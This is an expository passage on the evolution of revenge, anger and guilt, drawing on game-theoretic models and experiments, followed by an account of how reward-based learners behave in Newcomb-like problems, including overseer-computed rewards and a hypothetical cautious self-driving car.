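These differences make sense if anger and gratitude evolved because they influenced other people's choices. Neither emotion can get a better offer from a computer or from a person who has no better option. But in one variant, some people rejected offers even though doing so cost them their own share and left the proposer's untouched. Akdeniz and van Veelen count this against theories in which people dislike inequality, because such a rejection makes the outcome less equal. It is also hard to explain as commitment, since a threat that costs the proposer nothing gives him no reason to offer more.

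They doubt the explanation from repeated dealings because people in experiments adjust quite accurately to the probability of meeting again, so it is odd to suppose that these people cannot recognize a one-shot game. Repetition also gives little reason to insist on equal shares in the ultimatum game. If two people take turns as proposer, each does about as well by taking the whole sum every other day as by taking half every day.

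Akdeniz and van Veelen also use a game about friendship. Each of two people is either lucky and gets 3 or unlucky and gets nothing, and a lucky one can help an unlucky one so that both end up with 2. If each is lucky half the time, two people who never help average 1.5, and two who always help average 1.75. Helping leaves the lucky person worse off, so a friend is valuable only if she will help at a loss to herself. They think this explains why people care so much about sincerity, and why people help a friend who could never repay them because they believe she would have done the same.

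Promises seem to strengthen such dispositions. In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, one player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other then proposed how to divide the money. More people invested when the second player could make promises, and the second players kept their promises.

In most laboratory games, players can't see how others behaved before, so a disposition to reject low offers only loses money. When Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let proposers see what responders had accepted in the past, responders demanded more. Some were presumably pretending to be tough, but Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that pretending is worthwhile only if some people really are tough. In another experiment, people who saw photographs of responders taken before they responded did somewhat better than chance at identifying those who had rejected an unfair offer.

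All this is good evidence that people's goodwill and ill will depend on what others have done and could have done. It counts heavily against explaining them by a fixed concern for others, but less against explaining them by repeated dealings, because a rule for dealing repeatedly with the same partner would also respond to what the partner did. Culture also matters, since most of the societies in a study of 15 small-scale societies made lower offers and accepted less than Western students do. The problem of mimics remains unsolved, and Akdeniz and van Veelen expect an endless contest between proposers, committed responders and those who only pretend to be committed.

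### Rejections that selection barely notices

Responders might also keep rejecting low offers even if they gain nothing by it. In the game with 4 euros, suppose that proposers offer 1 in only 2 games out of 100 and otherwise offer 2. A responder who rejects every offer of 1 then loses an average of 0.02 euros per game. Selection against such responders is so weak that a low rate of mutations or mistakes can keep them common. While they are common, proposers rarely make low offers, so rejecting those offers continues to cost little on average.

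John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson developed this idea in 1995 by modeling mistakes that are more frequent when they reduce payoffs less, and David Rand and colleagues developed it in 2013 by modeling mutations. Neither version requires people to recognize one another's tempers.

Akdeniz and van Veelen object that these models need very high mutation rates. They also argue that the models fail as accounts of cultural learning, in which people copy whatever earns the most and rejections survive because the loss is too small to weed them out. But responders in experiments know that they are giving up money, and they do it to get even. This argument is convincing only against the cultural version. If the variation is genetic, weak selection could have left people with a real desire to get even, which they act on knowingly, so the case against the genetic version depends on the mutation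 rates.

### Revenge as a lesson and anger as bargaining

McCullough and colleagues propose that revenge evolved because it deterred the offender from repeating the offense and onlookers from trying it themselves. The benefit comes after the act. Suppose the herder loses the equivalent of two goats by fighting the thief. If the fight stops the thief from taking three more next year, the herder comes out ahead without needing a commitment.

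Several findings fit this. In a 1977 experiment, men gave weaker electric shocks to someone who had insulted them if they expected to change places with him afterwards. People retaliate more when an audience has seen them wronged, although not every study finds this. An argument between two men in the street is twice as likely to turn violent if a third person is present.

The theory also explains forgiveness. McCullough and colleagues treat it as a second evolved system that restrains revenge when the offender is worth keeping as a partner. A strict commitment to retaliate rules out forgiveness, since an offender who expects to be forgiven has less to fear.

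Petersen, Sell and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice* (2010), see anger as a way of bargaining for better treatment. They suppose that each person has a rough measure of how much weight to give someone else's welfare. If a man gives your welfare half as much weight as his own, he will do up to 2 units of harm to you to gain 1 unit of benefit for himself. When you get angry, you push him to give your welfare more weight by threatening to harm him or, if you are friends, to stop cooperating.

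This theory predicts that stronger men will get angry more easily, because their threats are more effective. It also predicts that people will be angrier about the same harm if the offender gained little from it, since that shows how little the offender valued their welfare. Petersen and colleagues report studies that support both predictions. A simple rule of returning harm for harm would not predict the second. The first does not distinguish this theory from the commitment theory, because the herder's temper also depended on his strength. If he had been too weak to do the neighbor more harm than three goats were worth, the neighbor would have robbed him despite his temper.

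These theories differ most clearly over revenge that no one else sees, against someone the avenger will never meet again. In Frank's theory, the avenger is keeping a commitment that already benefited him by deterring other people from harming him. McCullough and colleagues explain a driver's rage at a stranger he will never see again as a deterrence system operating outside the conditions it evolved in. Both theories predict the rage, so observing it cannot show which is right.

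Evidence about reproduction bears more directly on whether selection favored vengeful people, but it conflicts. In 1988, the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, where revenge drives much of the warfare, men who had killed had more wives and children than men who had not. In 2009, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues found no such advantage for the most aggressive warriors among the Waorani of Ecuador.

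### Revenge that deters nobody

To deter, revenge should come soon after the offense and in a form the offender can easily connect with it. In *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019) found that outsiders judged revenge to be about as severe as the offense, but that it usually came after a delay and in a different area of life. For example, someone whose colleague took credit for her work might spread a story about his marriage months later. If he never connects the two, he doesn't learn that stealing credit leads to retaliation. They conclude that not all revenge is well suited to deterrence and that other motives may lie behind the more destructive kinds.

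Delay is less of a problem for the commitment account. A threat can deter an offense even if the avenger would take a year to carry it out, as long as the potential offender expects the revenge. But the account holds only if people know in advance who is vengeful, and they learn little about this from revenge that nobody can connect to an offense.

The mismatch does rule out deterrence as avengers' main aim. In a commentary on McCullough's theory, Adams (2013) argues that emotion often drives revenge more than deliberate decision does. In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, Wiegman says the motive doesn't aim at any future benefit, even if it evolved because of one. Wiegman also doubts that the motive began as deterrence. Rats fight back against intruders, but there is little evidence that they can tell deliberate harm from accidental harm, as the theories of McCullough and Petersen require. Wiegman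 therefore traces payback to much older contests over territory, mates and rank, in which each animal had to decide how long to persist.

A selector without foresight would produce this sort of mismatch under any of these theories. It favors a response to being wronged that was beneficial on average in the past, and the response then occurs whenever it is triggered, even when the original benefit is no longer available.

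Cultural change can lag behind in the same way. In *Revenge*, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019) see a logic in why and when people take revenge, but they also argue that cultural systems shape revenge and that revenge can change those systems. If Nisbett and Cohen are right about the South, its norms of honor once protected herds from thieves. The Southern students in Michigan had no herds to protect, but they still waited until the large man was three feet away before stepping aside.

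## 2001 to 2023: how guilt could pay for itself

Unlike revenge, which also hurts the offender, guilt mainly hurts the person who feels it. Deem and Ramsey (2016), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, contrast guilt with fear and disgust, whose benefits to the individual are easy to see. People who feel guilty suffer, withdraw from company, reveal their own offenses and risk being punished or exploited. Someone who felt no guilt and hid his offenses well would seem to do better.

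### Restraint and repair

Guilt can affect behavior before or after a wrong. People who expect to feel guilty may avoid doing wrong, and Frank relied on this effect when he treated guilt as a guarantee of honesty. After a wrong, people who feel guilty apologize, give presents, accept punishment or punish themselves.

In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (2016), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor models the behavior that guilt causes instead of the feeling. If selection favors the behavior, it also favors whatever produces it. This method can show when guilt would have been useful, but not that guilt had to evolve, because some other motive could have produced the same behavior.

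Restraint is the easier half to explain. In O'Connor's first case, which returns to Trivers's theory, guilt makes a hunter share her meat, and others then share theirs with her.

O'Connor's second case is the *stag hunt*. Two people who hunt stag together get 3 each. Hunting hare brings 2 whatever the other person does, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. A hunter who has promised to hunt stag may still be tempted by a hare, but if her partner keeps his word, giving in leaves her with 2 instead of 3. Guilt that keeps her hunting stag therefore benefits her, but only if more than two thirds of her partners also keep their word.

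### Apology after a mistake

In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) modeled repair in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In the main simulations, the game continues after each round with probability 0.95, so it lasts 20 rounds on average. In 1% of rounds in these simulations, a player does the opposite of what she intended.

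Such accidents hurt unforgiving players. A *grim trigger* player cooperates until her partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Two of them average about 34.6 points each over the whole relationship, compared with 40 if neither ever slipped. A *guilt-prone* player does the same, except that she gives up *c* points to apologize whenever she defects, and she keeps cooperating with partners who apologize. Two guilt-prone players average 39.8 − 0.2*c* points each. They lose little by apologizing because each slips only once in 100 rounds.

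Guilt-prone players are vulnerable to *fakers*, who defect in every round and apologize every time. If their apologies always work, a faker among guilt-prone players averages 59.4 − 19.8*c*, so guilt-prone players stay ahead only if *c* is above 1. An apology lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount, but the faker makes 99 for every one a guilt-prone player makes. O'Connor illustrates this with a baker's assistant who gets a cupcake a day as wages and steals an extra one. Cleaning the whole factory to show remorse is worthwhile if he wants to keep the job for years, but not if he plans to steal again tomorrow.

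The necessary cost falls quickly if people can sometimes recognize a fake apology. In the model, a partner who sees through one never trusts the faker again. The paper's formulas give these results:

| Chance that a fake apology works | A faker's average among guilt-prone players | Cost needed to keep fakers out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59.4 − 19.8*c* | above 1 |
| 98% | 48.7 − 19.8*c* | above 0.45 |
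| 95% | 40.4 − 19.8*c* | above 0.03 |
| 90% | 33.8 − 19.8*c* | none |

Honest people in this model can withstand fakers who succeed 90% of the time, whereas cheats who succeeded far less often eliminated them in the earlier example with Frank's mimics. The difference is that a faker here has to pass again in every round, so poor judges of character can protect themselves if they deal with the same person for long enough. The model assumes that genuine apologies always convince. If partners instead believed only 80% of genuine apologies and 65% of fake ones, they would be about as accurate as strangers were in the experiments on detecting defectors. With free apologies, guilt-prone pairs would then still average about 38 points, and a faker among them about 25.

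These figures show when an established guilt-prone population can keep out a few fakers. To see how often guilt would take over in the first place, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, starting from random mixtures of guilt-prone players, fakers, defectors and unconditional cooperators. Every population ended up either all guilt-prone or all defecting. Guilt took over most often at a cost of 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at a cost of 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. Both costs are well above the minimum in the table, presumably because many of these populations start with a lot of fakers, and a higher cost removes them sooner. When fake apologies worked less often than that, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve. Guilt also did better if apologies had a higher cost for fakers than for guilt-prone players, as they might if partners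 demanded more from people who seemed insincere.

It is harder to explain how guilt-prone players first appear among grim triggers. A guilt-prone newcomer loses some of her payoff by making apologies that nobody accepts, so she does slightly worse than the players around her. Her strategy combines apologizing and forgiving, which benefit her only if others do both. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare this to Robson's secret handshake and acknowledge that they don't explain how the two habits came to be linked.

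### Agents that punish themselves

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave each simulated agent an explicit guilt level that rises by one with each wrong. When the level reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can give up *γ* of its payoff to lower it by one, through an apology or self-punishment. Its partner gains nothing from this. In the main version, a single wrong triggers guilt.

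Their agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each per round, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while his partner loses 1. Besides unconditional cooperators, there are three main types:

- *Unemotional defectors* always defect and never pay.
- *Repeat offenders* pay *γ* after defecting, but go on defecting.
- *Reformers* defect in the first round, pay *γ*, and cooperate from then on.

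In the first version of the model, agents feel guilty about defecting whatever their partner does. A reformer who meets an unemotional defector loses *γ* after the first round and then 1 in each of the other nine, while the defector gains 18 in total. Unemotional defectors took over at every value of *γ*.

In the second version, agents feel guilty only if the partner cooperated or also showed guilt. A reformer now feels nothing after defecting against an unemotional defector, so she continues to defect and both get 0. With another reformer, she gets 9 − *γ*. A repeat offender still exploits her, but he has to pay in all ten rounds, which leaves him with 18 − 10*γ*. These are the totals at three levels of cost:

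| Cost of guilt (*γ*) | Reformer with a reformer | Unemotional defector with a reformer | Repeat offender with a reformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | −1 | 0 | −82 |

Reformers do best of the three when the guilt penalty *γ* is between 1 and 9. Below that range, repeat offenders can bear the penalty, and above it, reformers would be better off without guilt. More generally, if cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*, the penalty has to be more than *c* but less than (*b* − *c*) times the number of rounds left after the first. Agents who commit *G* more wrongs before guilt sets in have fewer rounds left to benefit, so the upper limit in this example falls to 9 − *G*.

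In simulations with 100 agents, reformers were the most common type in a much narrower range of *γ*, from about 1.0 to 1.5. When a cooperator's partner gained four times what the cooperator lost, instead of twice, the range was about 1.0 to 5.0. Unconditional cooperators are part of the reason the first range is so narrow. Among reformers, they lose 1 in the first round and gain 1 in each of the others, for a total of 8, which is more than the reformers' own 9 − *γ* when *γ* exceeds 1. So a *γ* high enough to keep repeat offenders out also gives an advantage to agents who never do wrong and so never lose *γ*, and unemotional defectors then exploit them.

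The list of strategies also omits an obvious way to cheat, which is to pay once, cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last. This strategy would earn 10 − *γ* against a reformer, 1 more than a reformer earns against another reformer. Rosenstock and O'Connor's model avoids this problem because its players never know which round is the last.

### Social and non-social guilt

The second version also lets agents see whether a partner feels guilty without losing any payoff. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) changed this. An agent with *social guilt* feels guilty only if her partner does too, and loses *γ*ₛ from her payoff for the effort of signaling her own guilt or observing his. An agent with *non-social guilt* attends only to her own behavior and avoids that loss. The population included both kinds of agent, repeat offenders of each kind,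 unemotional defectors and unconditional cooperators.

With the payoffs from the previous example, reformers with social guilt have the advantage over unemotional defectors if *γ* + 11*γ*ₛ is less than 9. The social cost *γ*ₛ has such a large coefficient because a reformer who meets an unemotional defector has to watch for signs of guilt in all ten rounds. Since *γ* must also be above 1 to discourage repeat offenders, *γ*ₛ can be at most about 0.7.

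Even then, social guilt can be replaced. When everyone has it, checking is wasted effort, so reformers with non-social guilt do better. But these reformers cooperate with anyone, so unemotional defectors replace them, and social guilt can then replace the defectors. In a population of 100 where everybody meets everybody, social guilt became common only when the social cost was small, and cooperation peaked when *γ* was close to the cost of cooperating, which was 1. Non-social guilt did not evolve.

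Social and non-social guilt both did better when agents interacted only with their neighbors and copied only them. On a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbors each, where the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, social guilt dominated for *γ* from about 1 to 8 if the social cost was 0 or 0.1. Some non-social guilt survived at social costs between 0.1 and 1. Non-social guilt became abundant in networks of 1,000 agents where a few had very many connections, provided the benefit was four times the cost. Guilt-prone agents in these networks formed clusters, which shielded those who didn't check their partners from most defectors. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), the journal version, reports the same pattern.

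Guilt doesn't explain all of this cooperation. With the larger benefit, unconditional cooperators, who feel no guilt, dominated the grid over a wide range of costs. Clustering alone can protect cooperation when the benefit is large enough, so the results with the smaller benefit are better evidence that guilt contributes.

### The right price for guilt

In the models of repair, self-punishment can survive selection only if it lowers a person's payoff by less than an honest person gains by resuming cooperation. Unless others can recognize cheats, it must also lower the payoff by more than a cheat gains from one more betrayal. In both sets of payoffs, betraying a cooperator brings 1 more than cooperating with him, and resumed cooperation brings 1 for each remaining round. 9 rounds remain in the model by Pereira and colleagues, and about 19 remain on average in Rosenstock and O'Connor's. If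 two people meet only once, they have no cooperation to resume, so self-punishment only lowers their payoff.

So the guilt that follows a wrong, unlike the herder's temper, is not a commitment in the strict sense, because a guilty person later regains, in the same relationship, what she lost by apologizing. The models also suggest that guilt needs to hurt only as much as it takes to convince partners who can't reliably tell who is sorry. If they could tell, an apology that involved no sacrifice would be enough.

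### Why anyone forgives

In *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, Ramsey and Deem (2022) object that earlier theories concentrate on restraint and neglect what happens after a wrong. Frank proposed two ways such emotions could have evolved, and they argue that neither explains guilt. The first requires a sign that is hard to fake, but guilt has no distinctive facial expression or posture. The second works through reputation, but observers can see that someone keeps agreements without knowing whether the reason is guilt, sympathy or fear, so reputation might favor reliable people without favoring guilt in particular. They add that tracking many people's reputations requires the kind of stable, complex society that Frank was trying to explain.

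The philosophers Richard Joyce and Scott James describe guilt as an internal punishment that deters people from breaking rules. Ramsey and Deem reply that guilt is mentally demanding, appeared late in human evolution and often accompanies depression and anxiety. They doubt that selection would have added such an emotion just to reinforce older ones that already encouraged cooperation. Joyce and James also don't explain why a group would welcome back someone who had confessed rather than take advantage of her.

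Ramsey and Deem's answer is empathy, which they believe evolved first, since simple forms of it occur in many other animals. Seeing a guilty person suffer is distressing, and people can relieve their own distress by relieving hers. Empathy also reduces anger, so the group punishes less and forgives more. Similarly, signs of remorse in modern courts make a conviction more likely, but generally lead to a lighter sentence in Western legal systems. Ramsey and Deem argue that empathy also explains why the harm guilt does to guilty people stays small enough for them to bear, which the formal models do not explain.

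The proposal is most useful for explaining how repair began. Once credible apologies are common, forgiving needs no special explanation, because each member of a guilt-prone pair in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model scores about five points more than grim triggers do. But the first person to apologize needed a partner already inclined to forgive, and empathy could have created that inclination.

Empathy could also have helped fakers, since people may pity a convincing display of suffering even if it is fake. Ramsey and Deem note that psychopaths reoffend at high rates and yet are the most successful at getting parole. They reply that people in small early communities remembered and discussed each other's conduct, and that confessing and making amends required sacrifices too great for most pretenders. This defense works only if empathy reduces what people lose by showing guilt, but not so much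 that cheats would gain by faking it.

Kurth, in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, argues that the proposal doesn't distinguish guilt from shame, so it is unclear which emotion it explains. He thinks empathy may matter more to the origins of shame, and doubts that guilt is an adaptation. The formal models can't settle whether the emotion is guilt or shame, because they include only behavior and the losses it brings, and an ashamed person may apologize too.

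### Guilt by design

Several of these researchers want to build guilt into artificial agents. Pereira, Han and colleagues argued in *Guilt for Non-Humans* for including guilt in evolutionary models. The 2017 paper suggests that agents able to feel guilt could make a whole system more cooperative, even though guilt is costly to each of them. Han (2022) proposes in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that designers might give future artificial moral agents guilt to align their behavior with human expectations. Cimpeanu and colleagues add that the best way to distribute such agents depends on the network that connects them.

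In these models, guilt is a counter, a threshold and a deduction from the agent's score, and the agent doesn't have to feel anything. Pereira and colleagues describe an earlier design for battlefield robots that used only the counter and the threshold. The robot's guilt value rose when it or its operator judged that it had wrongly used lethal force, and past a set level the robot could no longer use it. This guilt didn't need to benefit the robot, because designers rather than selection put it there.

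## 2018 to 2021: what learning from reward favors when others predict the learner

In the models so far, selection favors some individuals over others, and most individuals keep one disposition for life. A learning algorithm adjusts a single system, which tries different actions and repeats those that bring high reward. Whether learning favors the same commitments as natural selection depends on how the algorithm assigns credit for the reward.

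### Repeating what worked

Under the *law of effect*, a learner in a familiar type of situation does whatever has been associated with the best results in the past. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) showed that such a learner ends up following EDT when it faces a series of Newcomb problems.

For the proof, suppose the learner meets the same problem many times and tries each action many times. By the law of large numbers, its average reward from an action approaches the expected reward given that action. If it then picks the action with the highest average, it does what EDT recommends. With the demon from the first section, one-boxing has a much higher average reward, so the learner takes one box. It doesn't need a belief about whether its choice affects what is in the box.

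Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, but it assumes that the problems are alike, that the learner keeps trying both actions, and that the demon is right as often when the learner picks an action at random to explore as when it doesn't. The last assumption is demanding, since a brain scan the night before might reveal the learner's habits but not how a coin will land in the morning.

### When an overseer computes the reward

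In this proof, the reward is the money itself, but in AI training a person or program often has to work out the reward. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer, who scores each action by estimating how much good it did. The agent and the overseer may follow different decision theories.

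Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, one box holds $1,000, and the other may hold $1,000,000. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, she scores it by that amount, whatever her decision theory. An agent that follows EDT expects $900,000 from taking only the second box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes only the second. An agent that follows CDT takes both, so the choice depends on the agent's decision theory rather than the overseer's.

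Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. Her decision theory then determines what the agent does, whether the agent uses EDT or CDT. If she uses EDT, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Even a CDT agent then takes one box, because its choice causes its score. If she uses CDT, she treats the chance that the box is full as fixed and scores two-boxing 1,000 higher, so even an EDT agent takes both.

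Once the agent has taken both boxes, a CDT overseer who hasn't seen the money also believes that it probably got only $1,000. But if she bases her scores on such beliefs, she rewards one-boxing, which she considers a mistake. To train the agent to two-box, she has to give scores that don't match what she believes it got.

If designers want the overseer's decision theory to prevail, Oesterheld advises having her score actions before she learns anything new about their results, although this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. He assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and a known decision theory. If the reward is simply the observed result, a trained system's behavior therefore depends on how it learned to choose, which his analysis leaves open.

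### Rewards that depend on the policy

In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues answered this for one large family of algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. *Reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from reward, usually assumes that the result of an action depends only on the action and the current state of the environment. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *π*) and the next state can depend on the policy *π* as well as the state *s* and the action *a*. The model doesn't require anyone who responds to the policy to do so rationally.

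Their version of Newcomb's problem has only one state. The policy takes one box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p*, but not which action the learner will draw this time, and fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The opaque box holds 10 when full, and the transparent box always holds 5.

| | Opaque box full (probability *p*) | Opaque box empty (probability 1 − *p*) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
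| **Take one box** | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
| **Take both** | 15 | 5 | 10*p* + 5 |

Taking both boxes brings 5 more in every case. But the policy as a whole averages

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

which rises with *p*. Always taking one box brings 10, and always taking both brings 5.

The result has two parts. The *action effect* comes from the action the learner takes, and the *policy effect* comes from others predicting, reading or sharing the policy. Suppose a learner raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6. It gives up the extra 5 in one more trial out of ten, an action effect of −0.5 per trial. The predictor also fills the box in one more trial out of ten, a policy effect of +1 per trial. The learner gains 0.5 per trial overall.

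### Why learners settle on two boxes

Bell and colleagues studied *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, such a learner updates its estimate *Q*(*a*). In a problem with a single state, the rule is

new *Q*(*a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*a*) + *α* × *r*

where *α* is the learning rate. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Now and then it *explores* by trying another one, and it does this less often as time goes on.

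If the learner settles on some value of *p*, its estimates approach the true averages, 10*p* for one box and 10*p* + 5 for both. Two-boxing has the higher estimate whatever *p* is, and in the long run the learner takes only the action with the highest estimate. So *p* must be 0, and the learner ends up with 5 per trial instead of the 10 it could have had by always taking one box.

It misses the extra reward because its estimates compare the two actions under the same policy. A high *p* raises its estimates for both actions, so the difference between them reflects only the action effect.

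The general theorem is that a value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on a *strongly ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward given that the learner follows that policy. Strong ratifiability is close to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, whereas Skyrms's version compared types in a population. The theorem applies to standard algorithms such as Q-learning if rewards vary continuously with the policy and the learning rates are suitable.

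The same thing happens if a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma used here against a copy of itself, and both cooperate with probability *p* but draw separately at random. Defecting then brings more on average whatever *p* is, as it did when strangers met at random. So the learner can settle only on defection, with a reward of 0.6, although two copies that always cooperated would get 0.9 each. With the same payoffs, cooperators took over Skyrms's population of clones.

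### Predicting the action or the policy

The 2018 and 2021 learners both repeat actions that have gone with high reward, but one takes a single box and the other settles on taking both. Their choices differ because the predictors track different things.

If the boxes are the same as in the 2021 model but the predictor foresees the action itself with 90% accuracy, even when the learner chooses at random, one-boxing averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 and two-boxing averages 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6. A value-based learner will therefore take one box. Bell and colleagues point out that most versions of Newcomb's problem are like this, and that they are ordinary reinforcement learning problems because the reward depends only on the action.

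When the predictor tracks only the learner's policy, exploration works like a randomized medical trial. Choosing at random breaks the correlation between the learner's action and everything that usually goes with it, including the prediction. The learner therefore measures what the action causes, and acts as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends.

Bell and colleagues think that, for AI, a predictor of policies is more realistic than a predictor of individual actions. A program can choose by pseudo-random draws that others can't foresee, but they can still learn the probabilities from its source code or, failing that, estimate them by running the program many times.

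A learner can also discover the policy effect by comparing whole policies. If it took one box for a thousand trials and then both boxes for a thousand, it would find average rewards of 10 and 5. Natural selection makes this kind of comparison, because an individual's fitness includes the effects of how others respond to its disposition. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001), predictors observe a player's type, and evolution favors players who account for their own predictability and take one box.

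Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that evaluates whole policies. They tested it with boxes worth 10 and 1 and a predictor that reads the policy imperfectly. The program took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. They had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test involved no learning. Bell and colleagues did not study policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly.

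### Learning that never settles

The theorem describes which policies learning can settle on, but learning may not settle at all. When rewards vary continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it or stay there.

In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if Death goes to the same city. Death knows his policy and picks each city with the same probability as he does. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never mixes evenly, so it cannot settle on a policy. If it mostly stays in Damascus, Death mostly goes there, and Aleppo starts to look safer. After it switches to Aleppo, the same thing happens in reverse.

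A *softmax* learner can mix actions, because it gives those with similar estimates similar probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still brings 5 and escaping him brings 10. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner is pushed away from the only ratifiable policy. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a win brings 1 and a loss −10, their simulated learners kept cycling between the actions.

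In the Newcomb model, failing to settle can even be an advantage. Consider a learner that takes the action with the higher average so far, except in 1% of trials, when it tries the other one. Suppose it starts by taking one box, which averages 9.9. The first time it tries both boxes, it almost certainly gets 15, so it switches. The predictor now expects two-boxing, so the learner gets only 5 in each of the next two trials. That lowers the average for two-boxing to 8.3, and the learner goes back to one box. From then on, when it tries both boxes, it usually gets 15, then takes both about once more and gets 5. The learner takes one box about 98% of the time without ever settling on it.

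This result depends on the learner's starting point and on its abrupt switches between policies. If the same learner starts by taking both boxes, it keeps doing so, because trying one box nearly always yields nothing. A softmax learner that changes its policy in small steps moves toward taking both boxes from any mixture of the two actions. At each step, the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the learner takes, so the only difference in expected reward is the extra 5 from taking both.

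### A temper that nobody tests

If the learner stops exploring, it can settle on any *weakly ratifiable* policy. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the same expected reward, so every policy that always takes the same action qualifies. A learner that already takes one box and never tries two can go on that way forever, even though reward hasn't favored one-boxing over two-boxing. Training could therefore preserve a commitment that came from elsewhere, such as the human writing that language models learn from first.

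Some optimal policies are not even weakly ratifiable. In another example from Bell and colleagues, two actions both bring less reward the further the policy is from an even mixture of them. If *q* is the probability of the first action, the second brings −100(*q* − 1/2)² and the first always brings 1 more. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.5. But because the first action always looks better, a value-based learner takes it more and more often. If the learner ends up always taking the first action, it gets −24 every time.

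Strong ratifiability, too, applies only to situations that the learner keeps encountering. Suppose the herder learns from reward, and his neighbor knows exactly how likely he is to chase a thief. The neighbor would eat or sell the three stolen goats before any fight, so he would gain them either way, but a fight would do him five goats' worth of harm. If the chance of a chase is *c*, stealing brings the neighbor 3 − 5*c* goats on average, so he steals only if *c* is below 60%. If *c* is higher, nobody robs the herder, so his temper survives because he never finds out that chasing a thief would leave him worse off than doing nothing.

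But suppose strangers who know nothing about him occasionally steal from him. Each time, chasing them leaves him two goats worse off than doing nothing. If he sometimes tries doing nothing, he will learn to prefer it, and the neighbor, who knows this, will start robbing him too. This would happen even if 99% of thieves could recognize his temper. Natural selection would keep the temper if just over 40% could, because the goats he keeps when thieves stay away also contribute to his fitness.

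The outcome changes if thieves stay away because they saw him chase the last one. The chase itself then deters later thieves, so a learner that gives enough weight to future rewards can learn to chase. Chasing is then an investment in reputation, like revenge in McCullough's theory, and not a commitment in the strict sense.

### The cautious car

Bell and colleagues open their paper with a modern counterpart of the herder, a hypothetical self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. It has fewer accidents on careful days, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys, so it learns to drive carefully.

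Once many such cars are on the roads, people learn that they rarely take risks, so drivers cut in front of them and refuse to give way. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying cautious automated cars.

They compare taking both boxes to driving in a way that lets others cut in without risk. Giving way may be better in each encounter, but a car known to give way will face more such encounters. The car would benefit from a reputation for holding firm, but it won't learn to earn one from daily comparisons between giving way and holding firm. Other road users may be better off as a result. A system that learned from the effects of its overall policy might discover that people get out of the way of a car known to risk collisions.

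In the car example, a game-theoretic analysis would assume that the other drivers choose their best reply to the car's policy. The model doesn't make this assumption, because most people probably don't reason well about rare and serious events such as crashes. Bell and colleagues add that most of the car's surroundings respond only to its actions, so they expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike.

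### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), which takes policy effects into account at the moment of choice. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in a copy of the agent and in the mind of someone who has predicted it. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an FDT agent cooperates because it treats both players' choices as one output.

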